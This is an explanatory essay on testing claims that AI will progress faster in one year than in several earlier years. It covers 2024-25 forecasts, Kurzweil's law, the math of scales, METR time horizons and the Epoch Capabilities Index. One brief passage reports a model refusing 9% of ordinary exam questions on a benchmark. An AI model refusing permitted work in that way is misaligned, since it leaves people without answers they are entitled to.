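# Testing claims that AI will progress more in one year than in several earlier years

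## What was claimed in 2024 and 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, investors, company heads and commentators made many claims about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) would advance compared with its past progress. Some said it would advance more in the next year or two than in several earlier years. Others argued in the same months that progress was slowing down. Both sides were talking mainly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies make these models by training a program to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The finished models can answer questions and write text and code.

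Researchers use benchmarks to compare these models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred science questions with known answers. The frontier is the best score that any released model has reached by a given date. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model. For years, companies improved their models mainly by increasing it.

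### Three claims and the people who made them

The boldest claim comes from All-In's *2025 Predictions with bestie Gavin Baker* (2025), a business podcast episode released on 3 January 2025. Baker, an investor, named AI as the trend to watch and predicted that it would make "more progress per quarter in 2025 than it did per year" in 2023 and 2024. According to Video Highlight's *2025 Predictions*, a summary of the episode, Baker's firm invests in companies of every size, from start-ups to the largest public companies, and focuses on consumer and technology businesses. Baker therefore had a financial stake in how other investors valued technology.

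Baker based the claim on two new OpenAI models, o1, released in September 2024, and its successor o3, announced on 20 December. Both are reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. The training relies largely on reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Baker argued that companies had until then improved models in one way, by training them on more text with more compute. Now they could also train models to reason and let them think longer when answering, and in Baker's view the gains from all three methods would multiply one another.

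Jack Clark had drawn a milder conclusion from the same model eleven days earlier. In Import AI (2024), a weekly newsletter, Clark wrote that AI progress in 2025 "should speed up further relative to 2024", and that almost nobody was "pricing in" how drastic it would be. As a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark had a stake in the industry's prospects, but the model he was praising came from OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. Anthropic had not yet released a reasoning model of its own, as The Decoder pointed out in *AI progress in 2025 will be "even more dramatic," says Anthropic co-founder*.

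Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, made a prediction about the next two years of AI at a panel discussion in Berlin on 7 February 2025. Journalists paraphrased it in different ways. According to Marketing AI Institute's *Sam Altman Just Made Some Eye-Popping Predictions About GPT-5*, he predicted that progress from February 2025 to February 2027 would be more impressive than progress in the previous two years. In a press photographer's caption, which PinkNews printed, he predicted that the pace of AI's "usefulness" would accelerate markedly. The two versions call for different evidence, because a model can become more useful just by getting cheaper or easier to work with.

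Commentators disagreed about how far to discount such statements. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* treated Altman's talk of the future as what to expect from the head of a for-profit company whose next big model was running late. Paul Roetzer, founder of the Marketing AI Institute, thought it "very, very nearsighted" to dismiss the Berlin predictions as a way to raise money. He pointed to a 2021 essay in which, in his view, Altman had foreseen much of what followed.

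### More in total, faster, or more impressive

Baker made a claim about total gain. If each quarter of 2025 brought more progress than either 2023 or 2024 as a whole, then 2025 brought more than four times as much progress as either year and more than twice as much as both combined. Clark made a weaker claim, about rate, which would be true if progress were even 10% faster in 2025 than in 2024.

Either a total-gain claim or a rate claim can be true while the other is false, so the first is not simply a stronger version of the second. A quantity that doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, gains 8 in the fourth year, more than the 7 it gained in the previous three, yet its growth rate is constant. If a test score rises by 10 points a year for two years and by 15 in the third, progress has sped up by half, but the third year still brings less than the first two together, 15 points against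 20. A year that brings more progress than several earlier years combined may therefore continue the existing trend if growth compounds, but it is a sharp break from the trend if growth comes in equal steps.

In an essay published just after the Berlin panel, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each equal step of improvement requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. For example, if the first step takes ten times the original resources, the second takes a hundred times and the third a thousand. Exponential growth in spending would then produce steady progress without acceleration. In the passage that Bored Reading reposted, Altman saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon.

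This is hard to reconcile with Baker's argument. If each of Baker's three axes doubles and they do multiply, the combined input is eight times as large, but on a logarithmic relation that produces only three doublings' worth of improvement. If the combined input had been doubling twice a year before 2025, it would have to double eight times a year, a factor of 256, for progress to be four times as fast. A new method that gets more out of the same resources could make up part of the difference, and Baker's case depends on reasoning training being such a method.

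Some claims about the rate of progress included a measure. Written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee said that computers once typically took 20 years to beat humans at a new benchmark, then five, and now one or two. Anyone could check these figures against a list of benchmarks. But the interval depends on how difficult the benchmark was for AI models when it was introduced. If its questions are just beyond the reach of current models, newer ones will soon beat it, whatever the pace of progress.

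Other claims are about impressions. One is the Marketing AI Institute's version of Altman's remark. Altman made another in an interview reported in TechRadar's *Just do it*, saying that the models of the next year or two would be "quite breathtaking". He also polled an audience in Berlin about such impressions. Some people raised their hands when he asked who felt smarter than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but few or none did when he asked who expected to be smarter than GPT-5, which did not yet exist.

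People's impressions of the pace of AI progress can change even when the underlying pace does not. One reason appears in Altman's essay, where he claims that the social and economic value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially when intelligence increases linearly. A model that goes from solving half of a programmer's tasks to solving nearly all of them may have improved no more than it did in the previous step, but it changes the programmer's working day. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and teacher of machine learning, wrote in *Think Technology is Moving Fast?*, a letter to readers at the end of 2024, that he thought the underlying technology had sped up over the previous two years and that applications had sped up more.

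People also quoted statements about AI fitting decades of science into a single year. At the same Berlin panel, according to All About Industries' *Head of Open AI*, Altman said that AI could cut the time needed for scientific discoveries from ten years to one, and that a hundred years of scientific work might one day fit into a year. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, told the Davos meeting in January 2025 that AI could achieve a century of scientific progress in five or ten years, as the World Economic Forum (2025) summarised it. The economist Matt Clancy, an optimist about AI in general, doubted that a decade was long enough for new technology to spread that far. These forecasts are about what AI will do for biology or physics, so a benchmark for language models could not test them.

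Prompted by an interviewer in December 2024, Altman described a world in which ten years' worth of discoveries arrived every year. "That to me would feel like superintelligence had arrived," he said. He was defining superintelligence, and gave no date for when such a world would exist. The remark reached many readers through Windows Central's *Sam Altman predicts superintelligence will trigger a 10x surge in AI breakthroughs* (2024), whose headline presented his definition as a prediction.

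### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Claims of this form are older than language models. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil made the best-known one in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He wrote that technology changed more in the nineteenth century than in the nine centuries before it, and more in the first twenty years of the twentieth century than in all of the nineteenth. He predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

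Behind the numbers stands one assumption, that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. Kurzweil's grounds for it were that each generation of tools helps to build the next, and that success attracts more money and effort. The arithmetic comes out if one credits each decade with the speed it reaches at its end. The first decade then yields 20 years of progress at the starting rate, the second 40 and the third 80. A century's worth is complete after 25 calendar years, which is Kurzweil's figure, and ten decades add up to 20,460. If the speed rises smoothly instead, progress after T years amounts to

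(10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1)

years at the starting rate. The same doubling then gives a century's worth in about 30 years and a total for the century of roughly 14,800. In a later article, *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil brought the claim down to shorter periods: the whole twentieth century had achieved what 20 years would at the rate of 2000, and the world would match that in the 14 years to 2014 and again in the seven after that.

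Kurzweil's strongest evidence was the price of computing. The computing speed that a given sum of money could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time of writing. Kurzweil also presented this series to general readers in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*. The shrinking doubling times show a real acceleration in computing speed per dollar, but progress in general has no unit to measure it in. To argue that progress as a whole was accelerating, Kurzweil relied on the shrinking gaps between milestones of Kurzweil's own choosing, from the first cells to the World Wide Web. A writer in 2001 will think of more turning points in the 1990s than in the 1490s, so the gaps on such a list would shrink somewhat even if nothing had sped up.

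Two of the essay's other arguments came up again in the debate about AI. Kurzweil observed that a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight, so people assume the pace they have recently experienced is normal. He also argued that a method improves exponentially only until its potential is exhausted, and then another replaces it. He counted the integrated circuit as the fifth technology in a row to sustain the growth of computing. At the end of 2024, people disagreed about whether language models had reached such a transition.

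### The dispute over a slowdown

The doubts were about pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from text. Researchers had found that models improved in a regular way as companies increased training compute and text together, and called this pattern a scaling law. Some people had already suspected that the pattern might be ending. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI* noted that Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, thought OpenAI's technology might already have reached a plateau. In June 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely predicted that the next generation of models would disappoint, because he had seen only marginal improvements since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

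By the winter, Anthropic was holding back a large model, Opus 3.5, and The Decoder relayed reports that its better performance did not justify the cost of running it. BGR cited reports of trouble in training GPT-5. Windows Central's *Sam Altman doubts he'll be smarter than GPT-5* said the leading companies were struggling to advance because they lacked high-quality text to train on. Clark's newsletter was confident, but it conceded the point in what Clark called a very narrow sense: larger models were gaining less over their predecessors on hard benchmarks than they used to.

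The scores that OpenAI published for o3 were evidence against this. Clark listed 88% on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems on which the previous best was 2%. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o3's rating would have placed it 175th among human competitors. *The new 'line go up' in AI* (2024) presented ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as the most dramatic case. GPT-3 scored 0% on it, GPT-4o scored 5% four years later, and o3 scored 75%. The post assumed that the old scaling law was dead and argued that longer thinking had replaced it.

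Lovely changed his position in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, written after the announcement of o3. He admitted that the June prediction had probably been wrong, and cited a benchmark of real programming problems on which the top score had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. He complained that the day after the announcement, readers could find headlines in the *New York Times*, *Wired*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg suggesting that AI was slowing down. He explained the headlines by arguing that progress had become hard to see, since few people need answers to doctoral-level science questions and so few notice when a model starts to get them right. To support his wider argument, he also cited a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reporting that scientists with AI tools discovered 44% more materials. He added a notice to the essay in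 May 2025, after MIT reviewed the paper and called for its withdrawal from public discussion.

Lovely and Clark both relied on the speed of releases. GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3, while OpenAI announced o3 about three months after o1. Clark quoted Jason Wei, an OpenAI researcher, who took the short interval as a sign of how fast the new method would progress. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a company decides when a model gets a new name, and the step from o1 to o3 may not have been as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Easy improvements are also still available in the first months of a new method.

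The scores also have limitations. The GPQA score was already 88% and could rise by at most 12 points, so the benchmark could not have measured another jump of the same size. o3 achieved some of its results by using extra compute while answering. According to Clark, the highest-scoring version used 170 times as much compute as the low-scoring one.

In January 2025 OpenAI committed to a $500 billion programme to build computing infrastructure in the United States. Around the same time, the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention with a capable model at a far lower cost. Clark expected companies to scale up both their base models and their reasoning training during 2025. In February, Ege Erdil of the research organisation Epoch AI published a forecast titled *AI progress is about to speed up*. Epoch AI later reported a break in the trend of its capabilities index in 2024, around the time the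 first reasoning models came out.

### What the sceptics argued

Much of the doubt was about the companies' larger promises, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at most mental work. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming*, reported for the news agency AFP that Altman saw AGI "coming into view" and that academics disputed this. Someone could think AGI was far off and still accept that AI would progress quickly in 2025. Other objections were about the pace of progress itself, and Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, described how they gained support during that year.

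The most serious doubt concerned thinking time. Reasoning models do better than their predecessors partly because they reason better and partly because they have longer to reason. Earlier models had almost no time to think, so giving them a minute per question was practical. Going from one minute to a hundred, for ordinary use, would need more computer chips than existed. Wiblin, drawing on analyses by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimated that longer thinking accounted for more than two thirds of the improvement. If that is right, most of the jump that impressed Baker and Clark was a gain companies could make only once. The estimate is based on what an outsider could piece together, since the companies keep the relevant numbers secret. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* recalls that even before o3, nobody knew how the economics of o1's approach would work out or how far the approach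 could go.

Reasoning training had a similar problem. A model may write hundreds of pages before answering, and the training process then indicates only whether the answer was right, not which steps mattered. Ord estimated that this training might yield one millionth as much learning per unit of compute as pre-training. Introducing reasoning training produced a large gain, but a second gain of that size might take a thousand times the compute.

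Another objection was that the progress was narrow. Enthusiasts had hoped that skill in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, would carry over to messier work. For most of 2025 it did not carry over well. Models that excelled at contest problems could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that models were becoming impressive at the rate the optimists predicted, but useful at the rate the pessimists predicted. Benchmarks consist largely of tasks with checkable answers, which is where reasoning training works best, so rising scores could overstate how much AI had improved overall.

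Baker came to think that pre-training had been declared finished too soon. In a later interview, transcribed in Versolexis' *GPUs, TPUs, the economics of AI explained*, Baker said that Google's Gemini 3 had shown that the scaling laws for pre-training still held, while granting that they are only an empirical regularity that nobody can explain. Wiblin also had reservations about the sceptical case after laying it out. AI companies had scaled up pre-training, then training on human feedback, then reasoning. The returns from each had eventually fallen, but so far the companies had always found another method. Wiblin thought that everyone inside and outside the companies could only guess whether they would do so again.

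## Stating the claim so that it can fail

Gavin Baker did not explain how to measure the progress predicted for 2025. At the end of 2025, a supporter could have accurately cited whichever benchmark had improved most, and a critic could have accurately cited one that had stalled. To prevent this, whoever makes such a claim has to specify five things before seeing the data: the measure, the scale for comparing gains, the models that count, the dates, and the margin that counts as success.

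### What to fix before looking at the data

A single benchmark is the easiest measure to name, but few last long enough to compare several years before they saturate. Even before a benchmark saturates, the size of a jump in its score depends on which tasks the designers chose. Lizka Vaintrob uses FrontierMath as an example in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*. It has 300 problems, so a model that improves by 20 percentage points has solved 60 more. The same gain could come from getting better at mathematics in general or from acquiring one skill that unlocked 60 similar problems.

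Two other measures cover several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model, which Epoch AI estimates from the model's results on many benchmarks. The time horizon, from the research non-profit METR, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the discussion below *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI described the time horizon as concrete but narrow, since it covers mainly programming work, and the ECI as broader but abstract. The ECI is therefore better suited to claims about AI in general, and the time horizon to claims about automating software work.

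The claim also needs to specify which version of the measure it uses, because the measure's maintainers revise it. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimates for existing models changed mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. Epoch AI fits all its scores together, so new results for some models can shift the scores of others that have not been retested.

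Time horizon estimates also depend on how the data are fitted. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), other reasonable fits lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, by up to 100%. If the starting level came from one version or fit and the final level from another, part of the measured gain would come from the switch.

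The next choice is which models count. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in 2025. Its gains belong to 2025 if only released models count, but if announced models count, they add to the earlier progress that 2025 has to exceed. Baker had based the prediction partly on o3, so this choice alone could have decided whether it came true. Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to assess, because outsiders usually have only the company's word for what they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models, sometimes with a delay, and omits some releases.

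Cost can have a similar effect. o3 scored higher when it used more compute, so a claim about the best score at any price differs from a claim about the best score at a fixed price. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that the models in METR's tests had no time limit and a generous limit on how much text they could produce. Part of a rise in the time horizon may therefore come from letting models work for longer. Limiting the claim to, say, $10 of computing per task could exclude this effect, but testing the claim would then require different data.

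The choice of dates can also decide the result. A reference period that starts in January 2023 includes the jump to GPT-4, which came out that March, and one that starts in April leaves it out. Anyone who can pick the test year afterwards can choose twelve months that include two big releases. The measure can also limit which years can be compared. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it left out models from before 2023 because it had too few results for them, so nobody could use the index to compare 2023 with earlier years. The claim also has to specify whether progress in the test year must exceed progress in each earlier year or in all of them combined.

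The margin matters because the measurements are imprecise. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an elevenfold range. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, METR saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Without an agreed margin, supporters and critics can dispute whether a lead of 2%, or even 50%, is a success or noise.

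### Why the scale can decide the answer

Suppose that a quantity grows by the same factor g every year, and call its level at the start of the test year 1. By the end of the year it has reached g, so the year's gain is g − 1. The level n years before the test year was g^(−n), so the previous n years together gained 1 − g^(−n). The test year brings more than those n years combined when

g − 1 > 1 − g^(−n)

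If n is 1, any growth at all is enough. For two years, multiplying both sides by g² and rearranging gives

(g − 1)(g² − g − 1) > 0

Since g is greater than 1, this holds when g² > g + 1, which means g must be above about 1.618, the golden ratio. For three earlier years, the condition becomes g³ > g² + g + 1, and the threshold is about 1.839. Each additional year raises the threshold by less, and it never exceeds 2, because the earlier gains cannot add up to more than the level at the start of the final year, and a quantity that doubles gains that much in one year.

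The doubling-time thresholds are about 17 months for two earlier years, just under 14 months for three, and 12 months for any number. Anything that doubles in less than a year will therefore gain more in each year than in its whole previous history. The growth rate does not have to increase for this to remain true; the growth only has to continue.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so a quantity that grows by a constant factor g each year rises by log g every year. It rises by n × log g over the n years before the test year, and by only 1/n of that in the test year. For the claim to succeed, the test year's growth on this scale must be more than n times the earlier yearly average, which means the quantity must grow by a larger factor in the test year than over all n earlier years combined.

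The two answers can be far apart. For example, suppose the longest task AI can handle takes a person one minute at the start, and its length quadruples each year.

| Year | Length at the end of the year | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 minutes | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 minutes | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 64 minutes | 48 | 2 |

The length grows by 48 minutes in the third year, compared with 15 in the first two years combined, but it doubles only twice, compared with four times. Measured in minutes, the claim would hold even if progress slowed sharply and the length only doubled in the third year, from 16 minutes to 32, because the gain of 16 minutes would still exceed 15. Measured in doublings, the claim would hold only if the length grew more than sixteenfold in the third year, to over 256 minutes.

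*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 update, estimated that time horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 and were now growing about tenfold a year. Both factors are well above 2, so a typical year in either period would have added more, measured in minutes, than all earlier years combined. The claim would therefore have been true whether or not the pace had changed.

On a logarithmic scale, a year of tenfold growth would just exceed the two years of threefold growth before it, because 10 is more than 3 × 3. It would fall short of three threefold years, which multiply to 27. A second tenfold year would fall short of even the two years before it, which multiply to 3 × 10, or 30. Going from threefold to tenfold growth more than doubles the pace, so a claim of this kind can fail on a logarithmic scale even when progress really is accelerating sharply. Such a failure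 would count against Baker's claim but not against Jack Clark's milder one.

Baker's "per quarter" could also mean either the average quarter of 2025 or every quarter. If growth is steady at a factor of g per year, the average quarter of 2025 gains (g − 1)/4, while the whole of 2024 gained (g − 1)/g. The claim is therefore true on the first reading whenever g is greater than 4, which means a doubling time of less than six months. On the second reading, the earlier inequality applies with quarters in place of years and n equal to 4, so the quantity must grow by a factor of about 1.93 per quarter, or nearly 14 per year. Tenfold growth in a year would satisfy the first reading but not the second. On a logarithmic scale, steady growth fails both, since even the average quarter would need four times the pace of the faster of the two earlier years.

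No single scale is right for every purpose. Researchers usually rate chess programs with Elo scores. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that an Elo score is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and that doubling this measure doubles the odds of beating a given opponent. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, so some papers describe their progress as linear, but the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of winning.

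Ord also compares a system's reliability with the average time between its failures. Progress can slow down on the first measure while speeding up on the second. Suppose a model fails at one task in 10, a year later at one in 100, and a year after that at one in 1,000. Its success rate rises by 9 percentage points in the first year and by 0.9 in the second, a tenth as much. The average number of tasks per failure rises by 90 in the first year and by 900 in the second, ten times as much.

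When a quantity has been growing exponentially, a logarithmic scale is more practical for testing the claims in this debate. On that scale, a claim fails if the existing trend continues, so its success is evidence that the trend changed. If the time horizon is measured in minutes instead, the claim succeeds even if the trend continues. This holds whether or not doublings of the time horizon are equal steps in ability.

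### Whether AI ability has a unit

Comparing one year's progress with that of several years requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines scales by the changes one can make to their numbers without losing information. On an interval scale, one can multiply every number by the same positive constant and then add a constant to each. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does this, and the step from 20°C to 30°C remains half as large as the step from 100°C to 120°C. An interval scale can have an arbitrary zero, but a claim like "ten times better" requires a true one.

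In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis argued that AI ability has no such scale. He compared AI benchmarks with school examinations. If three pupils score 3, 4 and 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test, the third is probably the best at mathematics. But the marks do not measure the distances between the pupils' abilities, so it would be absurd to conclude that the gap between the second and third is exactly twice the gap between the first and second, or that the third is 50% better than the second.

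According to Lewis, answering the questions people ask about AI from a test score takes two steps. The first goes from the score to the trait the test measures, such as skill at answering mathematics questions, and the second goes from that trait to what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. Loose links are enough to show which model is better, but comparing the sizes of the gaps between models requires both links to be almost as strict as a law of nature. For example, a footballer who runs 10% faster is not a 10% better footballer, even though a stopwatch measures sprinting speed in perfectly good units.

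The link from score to trait is already in doubt. Statisticians estimate a hidden ability from test results with item response theory, a family of models that relate the chance of a correct answer to the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* gives a score from such a model as its example of an interval scale. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites researchers who disagree, because stretching or squeezing the ability scores in any way that preserves their order leaves an equally valid model. It also cites a defence of the equal steps, which is that in the simplest of these models, it is meaningful to say that a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. Lewis accepts this for the simplest models, but objects that such a scale would measure skill at answering the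 questions, so the second step would still be missing.

Epoch AI describes its index, the ECI, as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a gain from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. When the index came out, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, if the frontier rose by 15 points a year, the time horizon would grow eightfold a year. Each year would then bring half as much progress as the previous two combined in ECI points, but about seven times as much in minutes of time horizon.

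Lewis replies that the equal steps in the ECI come from an assumption about the shape of the curve linking ability to benchmark scores. He cites a comparison in which a straight line with its ends cut off fitted the data as well as the standard S-shaped curve. He grants that switching curves would change the details more than the overall picture. He worries more that the method assumes a curve of the same shape for every benchmark. If harder benchmarks have differently shaped curves, steady progress could look like acceleration, or the reverse.

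Lewis's most striking example is the 50% time horizon, which he gives as 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. The 426-minute gain exceeds the 293 minutes achieved by all earlier progress. If minutes measured ability, this one upgrade would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis takes this as a reason to reject minutes as a measure. The same thing happens whenever a model more than doubles the previous record, as the threshold of 2 implies. Lewis notes that if the horizon doubles every six months, the latest seven months always add more than all the progress before them.

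The Opus comparison depends heavily on METR's public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. METR found that leaving them out lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, while other models' horizons stay much the same. Opus 4.6 would then be at about 430 minutes, only about 140 above Opus 4.5, and the upgrade would no longer add more minutes than all earlier progress. But Lewis's argument does not depend on this pair. He also calculates that, in minutes, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

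Taking logarithms removes these results, but it does not guarantee that equal steps on the scale are equally hard. METR had assumed that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated this relationship from the data instead. The line was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 25-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than 3-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

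Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly. After rescaling, their estimates almost matched METR's logarithmic plot. Equal steps on that plot may therefore be closer to equal steps in ability than the uneven difficulty of the tasks suggests. But Nguyen and Fithian call the match a coincidence that would not have held if the line had been more strongly curved, and they see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same line.

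Measuring temperature was once difficult too. Lewis notes that mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers filled with them disagree. Physicists developed a proper scale only by improving their theories and instruments together over a long time. A reader of the essay added that the right scale still depends on the purpose, since cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Lewis thinks AI measurement might develop in the same way but does not expect this to happen soon.

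### Claims about a named measure

One can answer Lewis by giving up the universal unit and measuring progress in a specific one, such as minutes. Whether METR's time horizon rose by more minutes in 2025 than in 2023 and 2024 together is a factual question that doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Vaintrob distrusts most benchmark scores for much the same reasons as Lewis, but is less wary of measures that estimate a real-world quantity, such as time horizons. Lewis himself recommends replacing broad questions about AI with specific ones and arguing about each in its own units.

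This answer makes the claim testable but also narrower. A record rise in the time horizon, measured in minutes, is evidence about a particular set of software tasks. Baker was advising investors about AI as a whole, and extending the result that far still requires the second of Lewis's two steps. Someone who names a measure can also still choose a scale on which the claim was bound to succeed. The claim about minutes is precise, but if the time horizon doubled every seven months, it would come true every year.

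Lewis concedes that some scales are better than others, and writes that AI ability is closer to being linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the power of 250. But he thinks equal steps are useful only if they are almost exactly equal, which seems too strict for a comparison between years. Suppose the ECI rises by 30 points in the test year and by 20 in total over the two years before it. The conclusion that AI progressed more in the test year would be wrong only if a point gained that year were worth less than two thirds of an earlier point. If the gains were 21 and 20, a distortion of 5% would be enough to reverse the conclusion. A wide margin therefore protects against an uneven scale as well as against noise. Nobody knows how much it protects, because nobody knows how uneven the ECI is, and Lewis suspects that a change in the benchmarks explains its faster rise since 2024.

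### A testable version of the claim

The time horizon would be a risky choice for a claim about 2027. Ord notes that METR's longest tasks take a person about 16 hours, and that METR does not use that set to estimate horizons beyond this. The ECI has no maximum, and on its scale a steady trend makes the claim fail, so it suits a claim about AI in general. Its scores can shift when Epoch AI adds results, so all the figures should come from a single edition, published late enough to include models released in December. A claim about 2027 that could fail would then read:

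> The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by more points between 31 December 2026 and 31 December 2027 than it rose between 31 December 2024 and 31 December 2026. The frontier on a given date is the highest score of any model that the public could use by then, whatever it cost to use. All scores come from the edition of the index that is current on 31 March 2028. The claim succeeds if the gain in 2027 is at least 1.25 times the combined gain of 2025 and 2026, and fails if the gain in 2027 is no larger than that combined gain. Any result in between leaves the claim undecided.

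## Testing the claim with a combined benchmark index

Single benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare one year's progress with that of several earlier years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a longer period by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025, is a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. OpenAI's o1, the top model at the time, scored 8%, according to Epoch AI's results page for the model, *o1*. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measured a score of 59.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

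If we read these scores as amounts of progress, AI gained 8 points in its whole history up to o1 and 51 points in less than two years after it. The early gain is so small because of a floor effect. GPT-3 and GPT-4 would both have scored close to zero on an exam this hard, although GPT-4 was far more capable. There is also a ceiling effect, as with GPQA, because only 41 points remain to be gained.

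Scores on other benchmarks have approached 100% faster. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest problems in the FrontierMath collection, and the best contemporary model listed in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* solved 20%. Ten months later, OpenAI's announcement of a new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 98%. It also reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which had been released only half a year earlier as a successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles.

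The ARC-AGI-3 result also depended on the test set-up. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that OpenAI got 99.9% with its own software, which let the model keep its reasoning between requests. The same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's default software. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam despite refusing 9% of the questions. In other tests, its rank fell considerably if the testers counted refusals as failures instead of letting a second model answer.

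Another problem is contamination, where test questions or their answers get into the text that a model learns from. The model can then score well by remembering the answers. Contamination becomes more likely the longer a benchmark has been public, so it tends to inflate the newest scores most. This would favour the claim that the latest year was exceptional.

### How the index joins benchmarks

The method behind the ECI comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It begins with a simple assumption: a model's score rises roughly in proportion to its ability, unless the benchmark is so easy that the model gets everything right or so hard that it gets everything wrong. Smoothing the two corners produces an S-shaped curve. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

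σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, which is its ECI score, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty in the same units. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a more capable model should score higher.

The slope, α_b, determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases, and it depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a small improvement takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, and the slope is steep. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes 2.77/α_b points of capability. That is about 13 points for the original ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) and about 35 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks (slope 0.08). When the frontier rises by 12 to 16 points a year, ARC-AGI is useful for only about a year.

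The formula lets us compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other results connect them. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. A new model scores 73% on the harder one, and nobody has tested it on the easier one. Since σ(1) is 0.73 and σ(−1) is 0.27, the old model is 10 points above the easier benchmark and 10 points below the harder one. The new model is 10 points above the harder benchmark, so it is 20 points above the old model. That puts it 30 points above the easier benchmark, where the formula predicts it would score σ(3), or 95%.

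Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities, using all the results at once. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because it is hard to tell how capable a model is from scores near the floor or ceiling. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so any trend in the index comes from the benchmark results.

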